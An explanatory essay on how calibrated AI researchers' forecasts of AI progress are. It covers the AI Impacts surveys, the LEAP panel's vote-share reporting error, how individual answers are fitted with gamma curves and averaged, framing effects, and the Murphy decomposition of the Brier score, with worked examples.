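# How well calibrated AI experts' forecasts are, and how to compare survey answers between countries

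## What AI researchers are asked to forecast, and what calibration means

An expert forecast of AI progress is a statement, usually given as a probability, about what AI systems will be able to do by some date or how they will affect the world. People have collected such forecasts for half a century. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues knew of 19 surveys that had asked when machines would match human ability, the earliest from 1972 (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022).

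AI researchers are asked for forecasts because they know the technology, but predicting a technology is a different skill from knowing it. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. In an earlier paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cited a long study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolation. They also gave two reasons for hope: progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular over the long run, and the average of many people's guesses tends to beat the guess of one person picked at random.

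### What the surveys ask

In a typical set of questions, the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked when each of 39 tasks, such as folding laundry and coding a payment website from scratch, would become feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Each respondent saw four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

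The survey also asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group answered a nearly identical question about full automation of labor, which concerns occupations instead of tasks. Respondents also gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or some equally lasting and severe loss of human power.

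These questions differ widely in when, if ever, anyone can check the answers. A forecast about laundry can be checked in a few years. HLMI may be decades off, and a forecast of extinction can be checked only if extinction does not happen.

### Who has answered

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the longest series with nearly constant wording. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, runs it with collaborators and surveys researchers who have recently published at leading AI venues. In May and June 2016, the team contacted 1,634 authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 answered. In the summer of 2022, 738 authors from the same two conferences answered. In October 2023, the team expanded to six venues and contacted around 20,000 people, of whom 2,778 answered. It was the largest survey of AI researchers up to then.

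A newer wave exists. The team fielded it in December 2024 and published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained once the team had removed people it had invited by mistake. The year in which the combined answers reach a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. In the newest wave it is 2042. (Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 survey, a year off the published paper.)

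The survey's response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in December 2024. This would bias the results if worried researchers were more likely to take part. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that such a bias cannot explain much. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and respondents who had rarely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk of extinction or similar, 5%, as everybody else. This is a good answer to the charge that alarmists fill the sample, but it doesn't address another gap. According to Portfolio, the survey team says researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers may also know more than most about what is coming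 next.

In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 2,652 authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and used the forecasts of 296. They also recontacted people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, a rare chance to compare two forecasts from the same experts. The year by which this group gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people the shift was not statistically significant.

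The new respondents in 2019 forecast 2060, close to the 2016 and 2022 surveys' forecasts, but their question set a lower bar for machines. It required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the other surveys specified every task. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the 2019 team also changed many other questions.

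The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were a mix of subject experts and superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability of catastrophes from several sources, including AI, then argued in groups and could revise their estimates. The tournament was much smaller than the conference surveys, but its participants spent far longer on their answers than the roughly 15 minutes a survey takes.

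The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes as a three-year project, began in the summer of 2025. Every month it surveys computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave, from April and May 2026. In total, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both that wave and the first. Many of the panel's questions can be checked within months, such as how long a software task AI will be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026.

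LEAP makes its own panel the judge of questions about the distant future. In the eighth wave, for example, LEAP asked for the probability that before 2100 more than half of the panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. Such a question has a definite answer on a definite date, but the resulting probability is easy to misread because it is a forecast of the panel's vote, not directly of whether artificial general intelligence will exist.

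LEAP's organisers misreported the answers to one question in their launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best description of 2030. Someone who is 95% sure of moderate progress might still expect a fifth of a mixed panel to pick the rapid scenario. A reader objected in the comments, and the organisers later changed their wording.

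### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probability matches the observed frequency at every level. For example, if a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on 1,000 different days and it rains on about 700 of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. If it rains on 500, the forecaster has overstated the chance, and a listener who knows the record should treat a 70% forecast as a 50% chance. The same check applies to the days that got 10%, 20% and so on.

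Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should not expect exactly 700 rainy days, since chance alone can move the count by up to 30 or so either way. Over ten days, it could easily rain on five or on nine. A single dry day after a 70% forecast is almost no evidence of poor calibration, so measuring calibration takes many resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcome is now known.

Calibration is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Suppose it rains in a town on 300 days out of 1,000. Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, and she is perfectly calibrated because it rains on 30% of those days. To do this, she needs to know only how often it rains there. Ben forecasts 90% on 250 days, and it rains on 225 of them. He forecasts 10% on the other 750, and it rains on 75. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are more useful because they separate the days when rain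 is likely from the days when it isn't.

Ben's forecasts have resolution, which Ann's lack, because his different answers separate the wet days from the dry ones. The Brier score, the usual measure of a probability forecast, rewards both calibration and resolution, and can be split into a part for each.

A researcher who believes that about half of all predicted AI milestones arrive on time could give each one a 50% chance. If about half do arrive on time, these forecasts will be well calibrated, but they won't show which milestones are more likely to arrive on time.

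AI forecasters rarely find out whether they were right, whereas weather forecasters find out every day. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Surveying more people does not solve this problem. In 2023, 1,714 people forecast when HLMI would arrive, but all their forecasts will be tested against the same event.

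The shorter-term milestones are better for testing calibration, and there are dozens of them, but the forecasts are far from independent. If AI as a whole moves faster than people expected, forecasts about essays, songs and computer code will all miss in the same direction. That seems to have happened lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts, superforecasters and the public had all underestimated progress over the previous 18 months. A run of such misses is evidence about calibration, but it is nearer to a single missed forecast than to many independent ones.

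### Knowledge, certainty and the use of numbers

A researcher's answer of "20%" for a milestone depends on three things. The first is the researcher's evidence, and how well it separates the milestones that will arrive from those that won't. The second is how confident that evidence makes the researcher feel. The third is how the researcher turns that confidence into a number. Some people write 50% to mean "no idea", some never go above 90% on principle, and some write 5% whenever they mean "very unlikely".

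The surveys contain direct evidence that forecasts depend on how respondents handle numbers. In 2023 the organisers asked a random half of respondents for the probability of high-level machine intelligence by certain years, and the other half for the years by which certain probabilities would be reached. These are two ways of asking the same question, but the 50% point was 34 years away for people given fixed years and 17 years away for people given fixed probabilities. Because the split was random, the two halves should have known the same things on average, so knowledge of AI cannot explain the gap. The wording may also have led people to think along different lines, so the gap need not come entirely from how they handle numbers.

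This problem is worse for very small probabilities. AI Impacts discusses the concern that a respondent who writes 5% for extinction really means something like 0.01%, and cites a 2023 experiment that gives it some support. The experimenters showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for answers in the form "1 in X". The estimates of extinction risk were nearly six orders of magnitude lower.

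Grace replies that somebody with a tiny number in mind who usually answers in whole percentages would write 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would write 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if those answers also stood for tiny numbers. People who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures than the rest. To her knowledge, the dramatic effect has also turned up only once. These replies make it unlikely that the typical 5% stands for one in a million, but it could still stand for 2% or 8%, and nothing in the surveys themselves could settle that.

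A record of resolved questions can help distinguish poor calibration from lack of knowledge. Suppose the events to which a researcher gives 60% happen nine times out of ten, and those to which she gives 40% happen one time in ten. She is good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but her probabilities are too close to 50%. Anyone with her record can correct them by reading her 60% as 90% and her 40% as 10%, which is called recalibration. If the two groups of events happen equally often, recalibration can't help, because the difference between her 60% and her 40% reflects no knowledge.

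We can't tell from her record alone why her numbers were too cautious. Someone who felt only 60% sure would have the same record as someone who felt 90% sure but avoids high numbers. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as how the same person answers questions on unrelated subjects.

### When groups answer differently

Two questions apply to all these surveys. How good are the forecasts, judging by those that have come due? And when groups of respondents in different countries give different answers, do they believe different things, or do they express much the same belief with different numbers?

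The second question arises because, in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In 2016, the forecasts were 30 years for the Asian group and 74 years for the North American group. Zhang and colleagues found a gap in the same direction in 2019, but it held up only in the analysis that did not account for how the question was framed. The groups are based on where respondents took their first degree, so many in the Asian group were working elsewhere when they answered.

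The gap also affects the headline dates. AI Impacts found that people with an Asian first degree were 84% as likely as the average invitee to answer the 2023 survey, so a sample that matched the field would presumably have given a somewhat earlier date for HLMI.

How to treat this gap depends on its cause. If researchers educated in Asia have better or worse information than others, their forecasts should score better or worse on milestones whose forecast dates have passed. If they hold similar beliefs but use the scale differently, some sign of that habit should appear in their answers to questions unrelated to AI.

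## How survey answers are turned into a forecast

The best-known result of the 2023 survey, a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, was calculated from 1,714 people's answers. The survey team made several choices in that calculation, and some other reasonable choices lead to quite different forecasts. The wording of the questions had an even larger effect, which exceeded the 44-year gap that the 2016 survey found between researchers educated in Asia and in North America. Explaining why two groups of researchers disagree therefore requires knowing the size of these effects.

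### From three answers to a curve

Respondents first read the definition of HLMI. The team asked them to consider when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. In the fixed-probabilities framing, half of them saw three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and, for each, typed the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. In the fixed-years framing, the other half saw three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and typed the probability of HLMI within each. Each respondent therefore supplied three pairs of a year and a probability.

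*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, lists the raw answers. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and their median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. A respondent who gave exactly those answers would not have stated the chance of HLMI within 30 years, and we could not directly average her answers with those of someone who was given fixed years and asked for probabilities.

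Grace and colleagues solved this by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start on the day of the survey and can have a long tail into the far future. Its density at *t* years is

$$f(t)=\frac{t^{k-1}e^{-t/\theta}}{\Gamma(k)\,\theta^{k}}$$

Here *k* sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter time, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that helps to make the total probability 1. Adding up the density from today to year *t* gives *F*(*t*), the probability that HLMI arrives within *t* years. For each respondent, the team chose the *k* and θ that made this sum as small as possible, where each *p* is a probability and each *t* the year that goes with it:

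$$(p_1-F(t_1))^2+(p_2-F(t_2))^2+(p_3-F(t_3))^2$$

Setting *k* = 1.5 and θ = 17 fits our respondent's answers very well. The curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53. It also gives a 68% chance of HLMI within 30 years, a figure she didn't provide. Respondents didn't see their fitted curves, so they couldn't object to them.

Other people's answers fit less well, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can pass through two of a person's points but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that roughly the worst 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One person gave the event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, a 777-fold change in the odds. Squared error barely reflects this, because a gap of a few percentage points adds the same amount of error near certainty as it does near 50%.

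### Averaging the curves

Once everyone had a curve, the team took the plain average of their probabilities for each year. These averages form a single curve, and the headline date is the year it crosses 50%.

Suppose that Clara, David and Elena think HLMI is 50% likely within 10, 20 and 200 years, respectively. For simplicity, we represent each person's forecast by a gamma curve with *k* = 2, for which *F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/θ)e^(−*t*/θ) and the 50% point is at 1.68θ. The probability of HLMI within 20 years is then 85% on Clara's curve, 50% on David's and 1% on Elena's, so the average is 45%. The average reaches 50% after about 23 years.

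| Years until HLMI is | 10% likely | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 3 | 10 | 23 |
| David | 6 | 20 | 46 |
| Elena | 63 | 200 | 464 |
| Average of the three curves | 5 | 23 | 291 |
| Median of the three curves | 6 | 20 | 46 |

The median of the three 50% dates is David's 20 years, so the two methods differ by only 3 years at 50%. The mean of the dates would be 77 years. If Elena changes her date from 200 years to 2,000, the mean jumps to 677, the median stays at 20, and the average curve crosses 50% only about half a year later. Real respondents give answers like Elena's. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for when HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000 years away, while the median was 50.

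The two methods differ far more at the ends of the curve. By the time the average curve reaches 90%, Clara and David have been practically certain for two centuries, so the date depends entirely on Elena's forecast. At the other end, Clara alone pulls the average up, so it reaches 10% before the median does. The published forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 could therefore come from a minority who gave very early dates, even if most respondents rule out 2027.

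The average curve also mixes each person's own uncertainty with the disagreement between people. An average of 45% could come from three people who all say 45%, or from people with firm and opposite views. For an event that either happens or doesn't, a standard identity separates the two:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{average of }p(1-p)+\text{variance of }p$$

The left side is the total uncertainty in the averaged forecast. On the right, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty people express about their own forecasts, and the variance of *p* is their disagreement. For Clara, David and Elena after 20 years, the total is 0.25, of which 0.13 is the uncertainty they express and 0.12, almost half, is disagreement.

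For full automation of labor (FAOL), the share of uncertainty that comes from disagreement is probably much higher. Adamczewski plotted the respondents' fitted probabilities for 2080 and 2100 and found large clusters near 0% and 100%. When nearly everybody is that certain, the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is close to zero and disagreement accounts for almost all the uncertainty. An average forecast of around 50% for such a year matches hardly anyone's opinion. The HLMI answers are also skewed, but they don't form two opposing clusters.

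Readers of the published charts can easily miss how much the respondents disagree, because the shaded band around the average curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average opinion. The band is narrow because there are so many respondents. Adamczewski calculates that a band wide enough for 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart. When he combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048.

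### How much the method matters

Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with several others, including curves he designed to pass through all three of a person's points. He also tried a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily. None of these changes moved the combined forecast much. This finding is more believable because he had some reason to hope that his own curves would matter. Some fits are poor, but most are acceptable.

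The method of combining individual forecasts matters more. When he used the median instead of the mean, the curve for every forecast he checked started lower, rose more steeply and ended higher, as in the table above. The 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL stayed close to the published ones, but the early and late parts of the curves moved a good deal.

It is hard to say which method is right. The simple justification for the mean is that if you picked a respondent at random and drew an outcome from that person's forecast, your chance of drawing HLMI by 2047 would be the average of all respondents' probabilities. But the mean also makes the combined forecast less certain than most of the individual forecasts. The median resists extreme answers but ignores how extreme they are. Adamczewski prefers the median only because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the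 median year for each probability, and he rates his confidence that it is an improvement as very low.

Many people recommend combining probabilities with the geometric mean of odds, which is much more sensitive to differences between small probabilities than a plain average is. The plain average of two forecasts of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and if the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average only falls to 5.05%. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. However, it works poorly on these surveys because many respondents answer 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the result zero. Adamczewski could use it only after capping the extreme answers, and the result then depended heavily on the cap. To reproduce the survey's plain average, he had to replace everything below about 10% with 10% and everything above about 90% with 90%. That cap is severe because the survey asks for dates at exactly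 those two levels.

His headline figure differs from the published ones mainly because he pooled the answers on HLMI and FAOL and gave each question equal weight.

| Forecast from the 2023 data | 20% likely by | 50% likely by | 80% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median curve | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

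His rerun of the original method gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, while Grace and colleagues published 2116. That difference is tiny compared with the others in the table. The year 2843 has the same cause as Elena's 291 years. People who think full automation is very far away, or will never come, keep the average below 80% for centuries.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The published forecast of 2047 is 24 years after the survey. It combines answers from the half of respondents who were given fixed years, whose 50% date was 34 years away, with answers from the half who were given fixed probabilities, whose 50% date was 17 years away.

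The gap is as clear in the raw answers as in the fitted curves. For the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. For the half given fixed years, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years.

Asking about fixed years also produced later forecasts on narrower questions. Respondents asked about 2043 gave a median 50% chance that AI could do the whole job of a retail salesperson by then. Among those asked to name the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The same effect appeared in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so it isn't a fluke of one sample.

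A plausible cause is that people take the numbers in the question as a hint. Someone who sees "10 years, 20 years, 40 years" may assume those are sensible horizons and spread the probability over them. Someone asked when the chance will reach 90% must name a time by which the event is nearly certain, and may choose a round number that feels far off, such as 50 years. A habit of answering 50% when in doubt would also affect the two halves of the respondents differently, since only the fixed-years half enters probabilities. I know of no test that separates these causes.

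Whatever the cause, the size of the effect limits what anyone can read into a single date. Some trends are still visible, since even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, is shorter than the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast. Analysts comparing two groups of respondents have to check that both groups contain the same mix of framings, or part of the difference may come from the questionnaire.

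### Every task or every occupation

The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger still. In 2023 the 50% date for FAOL was 2116, 69 years after the one for HLMI, and the gap has been more than sixty years in all three published surveys. The two dates also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the HLMI date moved a year earlier and the FAOL date moved later, from 2136 to 2164.

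This seems inconsistent. An occupation is a set of tasks, or one complicated task, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job. FAOL should then arrive with HLMI or soon after.

Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Respondents may not see tasks and occupations as so closely connected. Only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so some FAOL respondents may have allowed for wars or collapses. The FAOL respondents also gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, before giving a date for all occupations. Thinking about the hardest case may well have led them to give a later date. In the preprint, the team also suggested that people imagine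 physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or that they answer about when employers will actually replace workers, despite instructions not to.

They conclude that they "do not know what accounts for this gap" between the answers to two questions that look equivalent. The explanations could be tested, for example by asking the HLMI question after the same series of occupations, or by adding the sentence about disruption to the FAOL question.

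The same survey provides a third estimate. Respondents said how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, and the team projected that rate forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak support for the earlier date, because each respondent judged a single research area, and reaching human level in one area is much easier than outperforming people at everything.

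Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He pooled the questions partly to stop people from choosing whichever date suits them. Pooling is reasonable if respondents understood both questions to be about the same event. If FAOL respondents were thinking of robots in every workplace and HLMI respondents were thinking of clever software, the pooled date of 2073 is not a forecast of either, and it is better to report both dates.

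### Percentages and odds

Forecasts of extinction involve no fitted curves, but wording can matter even more when the probabilities are tiny. The team behind the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, the team asked people from the same group to answer in the form "1 in X" and showed them ten examples, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

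However, the experiment changed the answer format and also gave participants a list of examples, most of them rare events. A percentage box encourages whole numbers from 1 to 99, which makes it awkward to express anything smaller than 1%. A list that runs down to 1 in 10 million encourages people to place extinction near the bottom. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would need to show the same examples as percentages to one group and as odds to another, and to vary how many of the examples are rare.

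Neither figure can be called the participants' real belief, because most of them had probably never put a number on extinction before, and the number they gave depended on the materials in front of them. AI researchers' answers may be more stable, since they use probabilities at work and many have thought about the subject. Grace and colleagues expect this too, though they acknowledge that a similar effect might be present in their own survey. Even if the effect on experts were a thousand times weaker, it would still change answers by a factor of 600, enough to turn 5% into less than 1 in 10,000.

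### The "23% chance of rapid progress"

A survey team can also make a mistake after collecting the answers, by describing them as answers to a question it never asked. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with a question in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which offered three scenarios for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. The institute reported a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the 23% was the expected share of the panel's votes for that scenario.

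In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025), Bouchard objected that the share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. A person who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario writes 30, and so does a person who is 99% sure of it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

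titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked the problem through with numbers. Imagine a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 49 out of 57 panel members to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 13 of them to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. LEAP scores answers by their squared distance from the truth, and the best answer under that rule is the average of the two shares, weighted by their probabilities. This comes to about 37% (titotal's own figure is 35%). If LEAP used the plain distance instead, her best answer would be about a fifth of the panel. Her belief about AI is the same throughout.

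Under the same assumptions about the panel, somebody who answers 23% must be almost certain that progress will not be rapid, because 13 mistaken votes out of 57 would account for the whole 23%.

The institute's reading holds in one special case. If a panellist is sure that the whole panel will agree and be right, the share of votes she expects equals her probability of the event, so her best answer under squared scoring is that probability. Bouchard's volcano example fits this case. Asked what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted, a person who sees a 51% chance of an eruption scores best by answering 51%, though Bouchard expected the answer to be 100%. But few panellists are likely to have worked this out in the middle of a long survey. The three scenarios took up three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and titotal reports that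 one superforecaster on the panel admitted answering a different question from the one asked.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report and the announcement, which now give the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended asking about the panel's votes because anyone can count them. It argued that a direct question about progress could never be scored, since people in 2030 may still disagree about how fast AI has progressed. Ezra Karger of the institute added that asking forecasters about their peers is useful when a forecaster is known to be stubborn, because it separates that person's view from the group's. He also pointed out that each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence, and titotal agreed that the error didn't overturn them.

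Bouchard also thought that the lowest option was set far too high and would nudge people towards expecting more progress. Even this slow scenario included household robots that load a dishwasher and AI that can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, answered that panellists could still choose it as the nearest match if they expected slower progress, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already come true. To settle whether the options pushed the answers up, a random half of the panel would need to be given a second version of the question with a lower bottom option.

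To address the vote-share problem, titotal proposed asking panellists directly for the probability of each scenario, then asking how they expect the panel to vote. The first answer would show what they believe, and the institute could score the second in 2030.

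## How the Brier score is split into knowledge and use of numbers

Once a forecast's date has passed, the event has either happened or not, and anyone can measure how far the stated probability was from the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the two, where an event that happened counts as 1 and one that didn't counts as 0. For *N* forecasts *f* and outcomes *d*, it is

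$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-d_i)^2$$

A researcher who gives a milestone an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it arrives on time and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone with perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier complained that existing scoring systems encouraged forecasters to state whatever would score well instead of what they thought would happen. His version added the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2, and scores in some older papers are twice as large as they would be today.

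### Why the honest answer scores best

Suppose you believe that an event has probability *p* but write *q*. You expect to score (1 − *q*)² with probability *p* and *q*² with probability 1 − *p*, which gives an average of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=q^2-2pq+p$$
$$=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from your uncertainty and stays the same whatever you write. The other term, (*q* − *p*)², is zero if you write what you believe and positive if you write anything else. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

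If the Brier score used the gap between forecast and outcome without squaring it, forecasters could improve their expected scores by exaggerating. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely would expect a penalty of 0.42 if she wrote 70%, but only 0.30 if she wrote 100%.

Even a proper scoring rule stops rewarding honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. In *Who has the best probabilities*, MacKay (2025) describes a football forecasting tournament in his mathematics department at York. He was leading with a few matches to go, so he protected his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. Players just behind the leader have an incentive to gamble on extreme forecasts. A bonus for passing a threshold has a similar effect, and MacKay concludes that the reward has to be proportional to the score.

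The squared gap also explains why averaged forecasts do well. In the earlier example, Clara, David and Elena gave HLMI a chance of 85%, 50% and 1% within 20 years. If it arrives by then, their three Brier scores average 0.42, while their averaged forecast of 45% scores 0.30. The difference of 0.12 equals the variance of their forecasts, and it would be the same if HLMI didn't arrive. A group's averaged forecast therefore scores better than its members do on average whenever they disagree, even if none of them knows much.

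### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also proper, and lower is again better, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. If an event fails to happen, raising the forecast from 90% to 99% increases the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic score doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. A forecast of 100% for an event that doesn't happen gets an infinite logarithmic score.

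Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, preferred the Brier score because a single mistaken 0% or 100% gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score, which ruins the whole record. MacKay replies that this penalty is sometimes accurate, because a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome cannot bet again. For the AI surveys, the objection is practical. An analyst would have to cap the many answers of 0% and 100% before using the logarithmic score, as with the geometric mean of odds.

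The two scores also treat small errors near the ends of the scale differently. Writing 54% when you believe 50% adds 0.0016 to your expected Brier score, and so does writing 5% when you believe 1%. The logarithmic score penalizes the second error nearly eight times as heavily as the first, which matters for forecasts of very rare events.

With three or more possible outcomes, the Brier score can rank a forecast higher even though it gave less probability to what happened. MacKay imagines two forecasts for a football match. One gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and the other gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the first forecast gets the better Brier score, because the score also depends on how a forecaster spreads the remaining probability. The logarithmic score ignores that spread. The Brier score doesn't have this problem on yes-or-no questions, which most AI milestones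 are.

Both scores are in daily use. Among the public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic one.

### Three forecasters and twenty milestones

In a hypothetical example, forecasters A, B and C give probabilities that 20 AI milestones will arrive by the same deadline. A and B sort the milestones into the same two groups, ten "likely" and ten "unlikely". A gives every likely milestone 90% and every unlikely one 10%, while B gives 70% and 30%. C doesn't sort them and gives every milestone 50%. Seven of the likely milestones and three of the unlikely ones arrive in time.

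| Forecaster | "Likely" | "Unlikely" | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| B | 70% | 30% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

In each of A's groups, seven forecasts missed by 0.1 and three by 0.9, so her average score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81)/10 = 0.25. She ties with C even though her sorting contains information and his answers don't. She does worse than C on the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so A is as good as C only under a particular rule.

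### Murphy's split

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published the split of the Brier score that forecasters still use most. His derivation was long, but two pieces of algebra introduced earlier are enough to get the same result.

The milestones that got the same answer, *f*, form a group. If a share *o* of them arrived, the group's average score is *o*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *o*)*f*². This is the expression from the proof of propriety, with an observed frequency in place of a belief, so it equals (*f* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*). The calibration error is the average of the first term over all the groups, weighted by group size.

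That leaves the average of *o*(1 − *o*). The identity that separated personal uncertainty from disagreement in the averaged surveys applies here too: the total uncertainty equals the average uncertainty within the groups plus the variance between them. If *ō* is the share of all milestones that arrived, the average of *o*(1 − *o*) is therefore *ō*(1 − *ō*) minus the variance of the group frequencies. That variance is the resolution. With *n* for the number of forecasts in group *j*, the whole split is

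$$BS=\underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{outcome variance}}-\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(o_j-\bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_j n_j(f_j-o_j)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

Outcome variance depends only on the events. It peaks at 0.25 when half of them happen, and it equals the score of someone who gives every event the overall frequency. Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies are from the overall frequency. Higher resolution lowers the score, and the probabilities assigned to the groups don't affect it. Calibration error measures how far those probabilities are from the groups' frequencies.

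| Forecaster | Outcome variance | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A and B have the same resolution because they sorted the milestones the same way. Both of A's numbers are 20 points from the frequencies, so her calibration error is 0.2², or 0.04, which cancels the whole benefit of her sorting.

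*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that the split works for other proper scores too. On the logarithmic score, A has an outcome variance of 0.69, a resolution of 0.08 and a calibration error of 0.15, so her extreme numbers worsen her score by nearly twice as much as her sorting improves it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) applies Murphy's version to a language model's forecasts on prediction markets.

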